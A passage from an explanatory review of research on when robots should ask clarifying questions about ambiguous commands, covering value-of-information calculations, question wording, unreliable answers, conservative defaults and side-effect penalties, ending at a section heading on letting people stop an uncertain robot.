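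Asking is less useful when a robot may misunderstand the answer. If a robot received 80 correct answers per 100 questions but misread 30 of them, the threshold in the formula would fall from 0.59 to 0.24. The robot should then guess between two equally likely boxes instead of asking.

Some questions were also unnecessary because the robot could have got the answer from its own sensors. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force measurements, while the best one using images reached 55%. When the researchers gave the VLMs the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. Similarly, a robot should turn a box round and read its label before asking which box the speaker means.

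Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often a robot guesses correctly before it goes into service, then using that number in the formula. For unclear commands, an installer could stage several examples of each kind and count how many the robot interprets correctly. In the experiment, a single measured accuracy for each failure type was a better guide than the models' confidence in each case. The tests used only 35 or 36 simulated cases of each type, and larger models may respond better to costs.

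### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the robot learns the answer before it acts. With the two boxes at low stakes, guessing has an expected loss of 6. Asking reduces this to 2.25, before counting the loss of 3 from the question itself. The answer is worth 3.75, so asking is just worthwhile.

When the stakes are high, the same answer is worth 37.5 to a robot that would otherwise have to guess. If the robot can leave the boxes for a penalty of 8, the answer is worth only 0.95. A robot with a safe alternative that carries a small penalty has less to gain from asking, even though a mistake would be more serious.

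A question can reduce a robot's uncertainty but still have no value of information if the answer wouldn't change what the robot does. For example, a robot may not know whether a box holds novels or textbooks, but it doesn't need to ask if both go on the same shelf.

Lu and colleagues use this kind of calculation in their system for interpreting pointing. The system keeps the most likely targets, considers yes-or-no questions about their colour, size or position, and asks one if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. If two bottles had a 57% and a 43% chance of being the target, a question that distinguished them would be worth asking if the penalty were less than 43% of the reward for success. The calculation assumes that the person answers correctly. It also gives every failure a value of zero, so dropping something fragile counts the same as bringing the wrong bottle.

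*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to open-ended requests, where nobody can list the possible meanings in advance. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then drafts questions, simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and estimates how much the answers would improve its next action. It asks only if the best question is worth more than acting immediately, after subtracting the effort of reading and answering it.

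REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. With the examples, REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked. Without them, it roughly matched that system while asking one-eleventh as many questions. The users were simulated, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting work.

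REVOIR can also take into account that people correct mistakes without being asked. If the user can easily say "no, the other one", acting provides the same information as asking. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR needed less clarification overall when users could correct its answers, while the methods it was compared with needed more. This is a reason for a robot to act when it can hold its gripper over a box and wait for an objection, but not when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping glassware.

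General reasoning ability did not produce the same behaviour. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort on the factual questions, it asked for less clarification, and its accuracy showed only limited and irregular gains. They suggest the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question.

### Interruptions and limited attention

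The formula so far gives every question the same price, but a second question ten seconds after the first is more annoying than one an hour later. In the cooking system by Ghose and colleagues, the cost of interrupting jumps to a maximum after each question and falls in a straight line to a minimum:

$$C_q(t) = C_{\max} - (C_{\max} - C_{\min})\,\frac{\Delta t}{T_q} \quad \text{for } \Delta t < T_q$$

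Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the last question, and $T_q$ is how long the cost takes to reach its minimum and stay there. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal, divided by the maximum possible uncertainty for that number of goals, exceeds $C_q(t)$.

Suppose the cost starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 over ten steps. If two goals have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the uncertainty is 0.47 of its maximum, so the robot waits eight steps before asking. If the goals are equally probable, the uncertainty is at its maximum and the robot asks immediately. In the simulated cooking sessions, asking questions reduced the robot's mistakes from an average of 4.9 per session to between 3.1 and 4.1, depending on the language model. But the rule ignores the stakes, so the robot would interrupt as readily to choose between two pasta sauces as to find out whether a dish must be free of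 nuts.

In a warehouse, several robots may need the same supervisor. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this problem for software agents that can search for missing information, continue with other work or ask a person they all share. If one agent's question delays another's, that delay counts against asking. Suppose a supervisor is available half the time and two agents are stuck, one losing 4 units per period and the other 1. The supervisor should answer the first agent first. The second then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the supervisor loses 2 units on average.

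An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits. For example, a robot unsure which box to move could send its question, carry on clearing the chairs, and withdraw the question if it finds a label. An idle agent may do better to search for the answer before asking.

The best order for answering questions also depends on who else is waiting. In one example, a supervisor should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one. If a third agent arrives that only the supervisor can help, the supervisor should answer the less urgent question first, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find its own answer, leaving the supervisor free to help the third.

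In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these delays cost on average 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking. The policy was also tested with language models making purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it cost 11% less than a policy that ignored the delays. When the person was always available, it saved at most 2%. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so their results can help decide when to ask and whom to answer first, but not whether a robot should act while unsure.

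### When the person may be wrong

A person may interrupt a robot to correct it and still be mistaken. Someone who says "the glassware is in the left-hand box" may be remembering how things stood yesterday. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, present GAVA, which chooses between accepting a correction, rejecting it, checking it and asking the speaker about it. If $\pi$ is the probability that the correction is true, the expected costs of accepting and rejecting it are

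$$R_{\text{accept}} = (1-\pi)\,C_{FA}, \qquad R_{\text{reject}} = \pi\,C_{TR}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of accepting a false correction and $C_{TR}$ the cost of rejecting a true one. GAVA compares these with the costs of checking and asking.

In one example, a simulated robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user corrects it by saying that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With even odds that the user is right and a penalty of 1 for wrongly accepting or rejecting the correction, either choice has an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot goes to the cabinet and opens it. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

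Always checking is wasteful when common sense already makes a claim likely or unlikely. When Cheng and colleagues set $\pi$ from how often each object had appeared in each place in training data, GAVA saved the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.6 robot actions per correction in two sets of tests. It made four errors in 340 decisions in the first set and four in 308 in the second, where a policy that used the same probabilities without looking or asking made 32.

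It is less clear whether looking was better than asking the speaker. A version that could ask but not look did somewhat worse, but the difference could have been chance. The tests took place in a text-based household where opening a cabinet reveals everything inside. A real robot can overlook a saltshaker behind a plate, so failing to see it would be weaker evidence that the speaker was wrong.

### Learning when to ask

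A robot can also learn when to ask from records of what happened after earlier requests. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, did this for a robot that sometimes got stuck while exploring difficult terrain and needed a person to suggest a route. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to high rewards from recorded attempts, in this case 134 simulated missions. The system also learned to predict how well the robot would perform on its own and how much a person's help would improve its performance.

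Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the labels its software gave objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules (such as barely moving for 12 seconds), and one with the learned policy.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
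| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People's workload was highest when the robot never asked for help and they had to keep watching it for signs of trouble. Fewer interruptions therefore do not always mean less effort. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

The robot needed help with navigation, not with interpreting commands, and most participants were novices. A similar policy for unclear commands would need records of which questions changed what the robot did.

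Learning does not remove the need to set costs. In Jiang and colleagues' reward scheme, an alert that led to help and an increase of $\Delta$ in the explored area earned

$$r = 1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is between 6 and 11 points, compared with 1 point for a step of unaided progress and a penalty of 1 for an alert that brought no help and turned out to be unnecessary. These values are design choices, and different ones could have produced a robot that asked more or less often.

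### Who sets the costs

The penalties these studies assign to mistakes and interruptions are mostly assumptions. Pathak and Krishna, Derner, and Cheng and colleagues all chose them without measuring how much either one affects people. Derner's system leaves the penalties to the robot's operator, and REVOIR lets the user set the penalty for asking a question.

Both arrangements have problems. A factory operator may know what an hour of stopped production costs but underestimate the strain on a worker who answers questions all day. At home, the person giving the command may not own what the robot could break. A guest in a hurry might prefer that the robot guess, while the host would want it to ask about the glassware. One reasonable arrangement is for users to set how much weight the robot gives to avoiding questions, while the manufacturer sets a minimum weight, which users cannot lower, for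 avoiding injury and other serious harm.

Even with sensible settings, the robot has to recognise which loss applies to a mistake. Suppose it is 70% sure of its choice and assumes that a mistake would add a loss of 10, when the true figure is 100. It acts, with a true expected loss of 31, although leaving the boxes would have meant a loss of 8. If it instead assumes 100 when the true figure is 10, it leaves the boxes, for a loss of 8, when acting would have had an expected loss of 4. Underestimating the harm adds 23 units of expected loss in this example, compared with 4 for overestimating it.

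Even a small chance of serious damage can justify asking a question. A robot that doesn't know what is in the boxes can average the possible penalties for a mistake. If there is a one in ten chance that a mistake would add a penalty of 100 instead of 10, the average is 19 and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.59 to 0.76.

Errors in confidence have a similar effect. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when language models should hand a decision to a person, shows that a constant bias in confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If a robot overestimates its chance of being right by 0.10, a threshold of 0.91 lets it act when its true chance is only 0.81. At 0.81, with high stakes and no option to hold back, the expected loss is 20 for acting and about 12 for asking. Changing the losses assigned to each choice won't reliably fix this, because the robot's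 bias may differ between kinds of command. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring accuracy again whenever the model, the surroundings or the losses change.

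## Asking the question and using the answer

If the room has only two boxes, a robot that decides to ask can name both. With more boxes, it has to choose what to ask about and how to word the question, and then work out which box the answer refers to.

### Calculating which question tells the robot most

A common method is to pick the question that should remove the most uncertainty. Let $C$ be the set of $N$ boxes that the speaker might mean. If they are all equally probable, the uncertainty is $H(C) = \log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally probable boxes. A question about a property $a$, such as colour, divides the boxes into groups that share a value $v$, such as brown. The information gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it:

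$$IG(a) = H(C) - \sum_v p(v)\,H(C \mid a = v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of boxes with the value $v$.

Suppose there are four boxes, which makes the initial uncertainty 2 bits. Two are brown, one is white and one is blue. All four differ in size. Three are on the floor and one is on a shelf.

| Question about | Groups | Average uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
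| Colour | 2, 1, 1 | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Location | 3, 1 | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

A question about size is hard to answer, although any answer would identify a single box. The speaker would have to know whether the box is the second or third largest of the four, which is hard to judge by eye and harder from another room.

The calculation assumes that the speaker always answers correctly. If the speaker names the right size 70% of the time and each of the other three sizes 10%, the answer leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty. The gain falls to 0.64 bits, making size the worst of the three questions if people still answer the colour and location questions correctly. Size remains the best question only if the speaker gets it wrong less than about 7% of the time.

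### Making questions easy to answer

In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) add ease of answering to the calculation. They asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an everyday object, close it, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Printed text came first for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and rubbish bins, and shape for soft toys, which had no text. Size came last in all six categories, and material second to last.

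The robot uses a vision-language model (VLM) to list the features of each candidate, calculates the information gain for each feature and asks about the feature with the highest gain. If several features tie, it chooses the one that people ranked highest. The VLM then writes a short question that lists the possible answers, such as "Do you want the red, orange or white book?" If more than one candidate fits the answer, the robot repeats the calculation for those that remain.

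This method uses ease of answering only to break ties, so the robot would still ask about size in the example with four boxes. If each box also had a different label, questions about the label and the size would tie at 2 bits of information, and the robot would ask about the label because that is easier to answer.

Terashima and colleagues tested the method on 120 photographed scenes from a university campus. Online participants answered three questions about each scene and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote all the questions and then tried to identify the right object from each answer.

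| How the question was chosen | Right object found | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with ties broken by ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| VLM chose one feature | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| VLM wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |

A question can be easy to answer without distinguishing between the candidate objects. People found the VLM's single-feature questions easier than its unrestricted ones, but answers to the single-feature questions led to the right object less often.

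The experiment didn't test information gain alone, so it doesn't show how much the ease ranking contributed. The test was also favourable, because the researchers chose scenes that one good question could resolve and excluded objects the VLM had failed to detect. Participants could also see the picture while answering, whereas someone giving a command from another room couldn't see the scene.

### Wording a question for the listener

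Researchers were working on how robots should word their requests long before VLMs. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) had a team of small robots assemble an IKEA table. About every two minutes, a robot asked a person for help with a failure, such as a table leg slipping out of a gripper. The person then had to work out what the robot meant, the reverse of a robot interpreting a command.

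The robots already had a model that scored how well a sentence fitted an action. Choosing the sentence with the best fit favoured short, ambiguous requests such as "Give me the white leg", because each extra phrase could only lower the score. The researchers therefore scored each request by the probability that a listener would understand it correctly. In simplified form, for words $w$ and intended action $a^\star$,

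$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{fit}(w, a^\star)}{\sum_a \text{fit}(w, a)}$$

If there are several white legs, "the white leg" fits several actions about equally well, so the denominator is large and the score is low. "The white leg that is on the black table" fits only one action well and gets a higher score.

Tellex and colleagues showed online participants a scene and a request, and asked them which of five videos showed the right response. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

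| Request | Participants who chose the right video |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Sentence with the best fit | 52% |
| Sentence that a listener should understand best | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

Modelling the listener helped, but human writers did much better. Many participants confused the leg "near" the black table with the one "under" it, which the robot's model of a listener had apparently not predicted.

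In a second study, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. People responded without an error 78% of the time when the robots used the listener model and 57% of the time when the robots just said "Please help me". The proportion of problems that people eventually solved did not differ significantly, probably because they had 60 seconds to try several things. Some participants replied with clarifying questions, which the robots could not answer.

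*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that asked which object a person wanted. A Baxter robot stood at a table with two identical bowls, two markers and two spoons. It used the person's words and pointing to estimate how likely they were to want each object, and could hand one over, wait, or point at one and ask "this one?" It chose among these actions using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for planning when the robot can't directly observe something important, such as what the person wants.

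The robot could use an answer to learn about objects it had not mentioned. If the user wanted a marker and said "no" to one of the two, the robot inferred that they wanted the other.

Sixteen people each made 54 requests. When the objects were close together and pointing was unreliable, the robot that asked selectively was 11.1% more accurate than one that never asked, and about a second faster than one that always asked. When the objects were far apart, all three versions were more than 97% accurate, but always asking added 3.3 seconds per request.

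A newer POMDP from the same university, by He, Tellex and Liu, weighs pointing against words. According to Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* (2026), the system draws on research into how dogs interpret human pointing to handle gestures, and the robot can move to get a better view before it chooses an object.

A robot that only points and asks "This one?" doesn't tell the user what is unclear. Shridhar and Hsu (2018), in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction*, had a robot arm describe the object as well as point to it. Their system, INGRESS, generates a description of each candidate and looks for one that differs enough from the others, such as "this red cup". If none does, it describes where the object is in relation to other things. The user can answer "yes" or "no", or add a correction such as "no,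 the cup on the left", which INGRESS uses to search the remaining candidates again.

Eight people used INGRESS, and eight used a robot that pointed and asked "do you mean this object?" INGRESS needed 1.16 questions on average, and the pointing robot needed 1.91. Users rated whether the robot made clear what information it needed, giving INGRESS 4.4 out of 5 and the pointing robot 1.6. Users of the pointing robot could answer only yes or no, so some of the reduction in questions may have come from INGRESS allowing fuller answers rather than from better wording.

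### Training a model to ask useful questions

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a model to choose its questions through reinforcement learning. In a simulated home, the robot had to find one particular object among several that fitted a command, such as a green cup when the user had asked only for "the cup". The reward at each step was

$$r_t = r_1 \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} + r_2 \mathbb{1}_{\text{subgoal}} + r_3 \mathbb{1}_{\text{useful question}} - r_4 \mathbb{1}_{\text{over budget}} - r_5$$

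Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The model earned rewards for finishing the task, completing a necessary stage of it, or asking a question that helped identify the object. It lost points for every question beyond a limit, normally the minimum number needed, and a small amount at every step to discourage delay. During training, another language model with full information about the home judged which questions were useful.

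The reward for useful questions was essential. A model rewarded only for finishing the task never completed one and never asked a question. A model rewarded for finishing stages of the task succeeded 35% of the time in new homes, but asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary.

The table compares the full method with some alternatives. The harder tasks also took place in new homes and needed more questions than the training tasks.

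| Method | New homes: success | New homes: questions asked per question needed | Harder tasks: success | Harder tasks: questions asked per question needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| Imitating successful examples | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o, using camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, given a full description of the home and examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |

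The trained model was much more successful than the others that had to explore the home, but it asked more questions than necessary, typically about five when a task needed two. Versions trained with larger question budgets, up to four above the minimum, succeeded more often but also asked more questions. A developer can therefore set the budget to favor either a higher success rate or fewer questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that users may want different settings, since some will accept more failures in return for fewer questions.

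The simulated user was software that had been given the correct object. It answered only "yes" or "no", so each question could provide at most one bit of information. The model's questions could cover only an object's appearance, size or location. A real user might describe the cup fully in reply to the first question, making several others unnecessary, or might not remember where they left it.

### Asking about a whole arrangement

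A robot can't resolve "Tidy the desk" by choosing among a few candidates, because every object on the desk could go in several places. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues present a system for such requests in *CLARA* (2026). It is unrelated to the 2023 method of the same name, which gives a language model the same command 15 times.

A chatbot looks at a photograph of the scene and asks where things should go, for instance whether the books belong on the shelf or in a stack on the table. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes out the arrangement, and image-editing software produces a picture of it. The user can approve the picture or ask for changes. A picture can reveal a misunderstanding that a spoken summary would not, such as the books being on the wrong shelf.

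Six people tried the system on three scenes: an untidy desk, a dirty desk and a table with food to serve. They rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well the final picture matched their intention. CLARA scored 2.90, compared with 1.40 for Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture from the original request without asking anything. Satisfaction with the interaction was 3.37 for CLARA and 1.30 for Gemini. When Gemini used the instructions CLARA had obtained, it scored 2.97 for intention, so the improvement seems to have come from the questions and not from CLARA's image editing.

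A score of 2.90 is still below the middle of the scale. The study had six participants, so it gives only a rough idea of the benefit, and no robot moved anything. The researchers did the work in early 2025, with a chatbot and image generators much weaker than current ones. Pictures also introduce a source of confusion, because a user can't always tell whether a misplaced book comes from a misunderstanding or a drawing error.

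### Misheard, mistaken and inattentive answers

Each question gives the robot another chance to mishear. Whitney and colleagues expected the robot that always asked to be the most accurate when the objects were close together, but it was less accurate on average than the robot that asked selectively. The difference was not statistically significant, but they saw a likely cause during the trials, when the speech software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, but kitchens and workshops are noisy, and a one-word answer gives the software little context for correcting an error.

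The effect of a wrong answer depends on how the robot uses it. Terashima and colleagues' method keeps only the candidates that match the answer. If the speaker says "white" when they want the blue box, the robot discards the blue box and becomes certain of the wrong one. The researchers leave recovery from wrong answers to future work. A robot that instead lowers the probability of the blue box can return to that box if the speaker objects later.

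Probabilities help only if they reflect how reliable the answers are. Suppose the robot points at a box and asks "this one?", and its guess has a probability $p$ of being right. After it hears "yes", that probability becomes

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $t$ is the chance of hearing "yes" if the guess is right and $f$ is the chance of hearing it if the guess is wrong. Whitney and colleagues set these to 0.99 and 0.01, on the assumption that users cooperate and answer truthfully. If $p$ is 50%, a "yes" then raises it to 99%.

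A person who is cooking or on the phone may say "yes" without listening. If they say "yes" to 30% of wrong guesses, a "yes" raises the probability that the guess is right to only 77%. If they say "yes" to everything, the answer provides no information, but a robot designed for attentive users will still treat it as near-certain confirmation. Asking again in the same way doesn't help much, because the person may still not be listening.

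"The books or the glassware?" is a safer question because "yes" doesn't answer it, so a robot that hears "yes" can tell that something has gone wrong and ask again. The speaker may still repeat the last option without thinking. When a mistake would be serious, the robot could ask for a detail it hasn't mentioned, such as what is in the box. This takes more effort and is worthwhile only if the speaker is likely to know the answer.

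Even an attentive person may reply in words that the robot can't interpret. Pathak and Krishna found that some models' diagnoses became much less accurate when the answer hinted at the cause instead of naming it. Questions can also give people a false idea of what the robot understands. Six of the 16 people in the study by Whitney and colleagues wrongly thought the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". The robot's questions had often led to the right object anyway, which hid the limitation.

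The wording of a question also affects the answer. About 79% of the corrections people gave INGRESS followed the form of its question. When it asked about the apple on the bottom right, for example, a user replied "no, the apple on the top left". A few participants said they wouldn't have used such descriptions otherwise. This influence can be useful because it can encourage people to use words the robot understands, but it could be harmful if a question suggested which object to choose. Shridhar and Hsu's experiment couldn't test that, because after the robot asked its question, the researchers told participants to choose a different object from the one it suggested.

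Repeated questions may also annoy people so much that they stop using the robot. These studies can't show how often that happens. Tellex and colleagues' sessions lasted 15 minutes, and participants in such experiments have agreed to use the robot for that long. To measure how often people give up, researchers would need to leave robots in homes for weeks and record whether people still gave them commands.

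### When asking implies willingness

A question can also do harm when the robot should refuse the command. If someone says "punch the student" and the robot asks "Alice or Bob?", it appears willing to punch one of them. According to Grice's account of conversation, this is because people assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for relevant information, and which student is meant would be irrelevant if the robot were going to refuse either way. Refusing to punch Alice afterwards doesn't correct the impression, because the robot might still have been willing to punch Bob.

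Jackson and Williams (2019) tested this in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. Fifty-eight people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. They learned from the first video that one computer was running an experiment. They then rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

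Next, half of them watched a video of a person asking Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half watched one of the person asking it to knock the computer over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

Ratings rose more in the group that saw the harmful request, by about one standard deviation on both questions. For participants' own judgement, the 95% credible interval for this difference was about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, were above 300 for both questions. The video therefore seems to have changed people's views of knocking over a computer as well as their views of the robot.

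The design doesn't show that Pepper's question caused the change. Only one group heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that hearing the request could itself have made the act seem more acceptable. Participants may also have inferred that the computers weren't valuable. The study measured opinions immediately after a short video, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or changes behaviour.

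A second experiment addressed the main alternative explanation. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) showed 80 people a video in which an office worker, alone with Pepper, asks it to steal "the cash box". The request was the same in both versions, but in one Pepper asked whether the worker meant the green or the red box, and in the other it said that it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden.

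People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible (Bayes factor 19) and were much more likely to think that Pepper would agree (Bayes factor 12,924). They also rated its response as more appropriate and the robot as more intelligent. Since the request was identical, the difference must have come from Pepper's reply. However, the study collected no ratings before the video, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, the refusal may have strengthened it, or both.

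Jackson and Williams propose that a robot should rule out forbidden or impossible readings of a command before it asks what the person meant. Their software tests each reading by simulating it in a copy of the robot's model of the world. If several readings remain, the robot asks only about those. If none remain, it explains why it can't comply. If one remains, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one, then starts. In their example, a robot told to "get the vase" says it will fetch the plastic vase because it isn't allowed to handle the fragile one.

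The same check would have changed KnowNo's question about the two bowls. When the robot asks "Which one, plastic or metal?", it is offering to put metal in a microwave. A robot that ruled out the dangerous option first would say it was taking the plastic bowl because the metal one could cause a fire.

Acting on the only permitted reading is safe in the sense that the robot has already checked the action, but the person may have meant something else, such as the fragile vase or a third one that the robot can't see. Jackson and Williams accept this risk to avoid burdening people with questions, but say that the robot should wait for confirmation if a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences. They also note that it is less convincing to assume the person meant the permitted reading when the command has dozens of forbidden ones.

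A command such as "Take the thing to the place" could have hundreds of readings, too many to check in practice. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot check two or three of the most likely readings, then offer the acceptable ones along with "or did you mean something else?" The robot could instead say which words are unclear, which is more helpful than a general "I don't know what you mean".

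The method also depends on the robot knowing what is forbidden. "Steal" and "destroy" are easy to list, but the robot would also need to recognise when an ordinary action, such as moving a box, could be harmful in a particular place. Objecting can also make people like the robot less. Earlier work by Jackson and colleagues found this effect when the tone of a refusal didn't suit the seriousness of the request, so a robot should not refuse to lift a vase in the same tone it would use to refuse to rob an office.

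## Conservative defaults when the meaning stays unclear

A robot that asks for clarification may not get a usable answer. The speaker who said "move the box" may have left the room, or may be on the phone and reply "just move it". If the robot can't infer the meaning from the scene either, it needs a conservative default.

### Five possible defaults

| Default | With the two boxes | What the robot has to know |
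|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Leave both boxes where they are | Whether anything will get worse in the meantime |
| Do the part common to all readings | Clear the chairs that stand in the way of both boxes | Every plausible reading and the steps each one needs |
| Choose the reading that is easiest to undo | Push the books a short way across the floor | What it would take to put everything back |
| Choose the reading with the smallest worst case | Take the books, because the glassware could break | How bad each mistake could be |
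| Decline and explain | Say "I haven't moved anything because I can't tell which box you mean" | Which part of the command is unclear, and whether anyone is listening |

An idle robot can simply stay still when a command is unclear, but one that becomes unsure while carrying glassware downstairs must first put it down somewhere safe. For such cases, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that the robot secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait, in that order. Their company, Wybe Labs, presents this as a draft for testing, not a proven procedure.

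The assistant built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues unlocked the one door that led to both gems, a step common to both readings. Looking more closely at the boxes is also common to most readings. But this default depends on the robot having considered the right reading. If the speaker meant a third box in the hall, clearing the chairs achieves nothing, and it is a nuisance if someone had just set them out for guests.

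The interpretation that is easiest to undo may not be the one that risks the least harm. If a robot leaves books in a dark hallway, it can easily fetch them back, but someone could trip over them first. Cutting the tape on a box of printer paper can't be undone, but it hardly matters. Some actions also become harder to undo with time. For example, a robot can bring back a box it put out with the rubbish only until the lorry arrives.

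Declining a command and explaining why has an advantage over silently staying still, because the explanation helps the speaker rephrase the command. A speaker who sees only a motionless robot can't tell whether it has misheard, broken down or finished.

### Worst case or expected cost

Let $L(a, r)$ be the loss from action $a$ if reading $r$ is the right one. A robot can choose the action with the smallest possible maximum loss, or the one with the smallest expected loss:

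$$a_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_a \max_r L(a, r), \qquad a_{\text{exp}} = \arg\min_a \sum_r P(r)\,L(a, r)$$

The difference matters most when the robot is nearly sure. The table uses the same illustrative losses as before, with a mistake over the glassware ten times as bad as one over the books. The robot is now 99% sure that the speaker means the glassware.

| Action | Loss if the speaker meant the books | Loss if the speaker meant the glassware | Worst case | Expected loss |
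|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the books | 1 | 11 | 11 | 10.9 |
| Take the glassware | 101 | 1 | 101 | 2.0 |
| Leave both | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

A robot that minimises the worst case leaves both boxes alone, even at 99.99% confidence about which one the speaker meant, because the rule ignores probabilities. This is also the rule's main attraction, since language models' confidence is a poor guide to what a speaker means and errors in it can't affect the robot's choice.

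The result of comparing worst cases depends on which readings the robot considers. Every action, including staying still, has a catastrophic worst case under some far-fetched reading, and that one reading can then decide what the robot does. A developer could limit the comparison to the readings in a prediction set. If the set contains the right reading at least 85% of the time, the loss exceeds the worst case in the set at most 15% of the time. But conformal prediction drops improbable readings regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. If taking the glassware by mistake added a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance of that mistake would raise the expected loss from 2 to about 101. A robot that limits the comparison this way should therefore keep any reading under which its action would do severe harm, even an unlikely one.

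### Measuring how much an action changes

Both rules need someone to say in advance how bad each outcome is. Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising actions that close off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the actual state of the world $s_t$ with the state $s'_t$ that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing:

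$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $s$. Breaking a glass reduces $R$ to zero for every state in which that glass is whole. Carrying the books next door has a small penalty, because the robot can bring them back.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) looks at goals instead of states. It penalises an action $a$ by

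$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the robot could pursue the $i$-th of a set of other goals, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The goals can be random, because an action that wrecks something tends to affect many of them. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the robot from acquiring more power over its surroundings than the task needs. Both groups tested their penalties in a simple grid where an agent has to push a box out of its way, and both penalties led it to avoid jamming the box irreversibly into a corner.

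Neither measure accounts for what people value. Breaking a jam jar makes about as many states unreachable as breaking an heirloom vase. Both measures also track only the robot's options and ignore people's. If the robot leaves the box of books against a bedroom door with someone inside, the penalty is small because the robot can move the box again. And because both measures compare the robot's actions with doing nothing, doing nothing has no penalty even when someone is already in danger.

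### Why an uncertain robot should let people stop it

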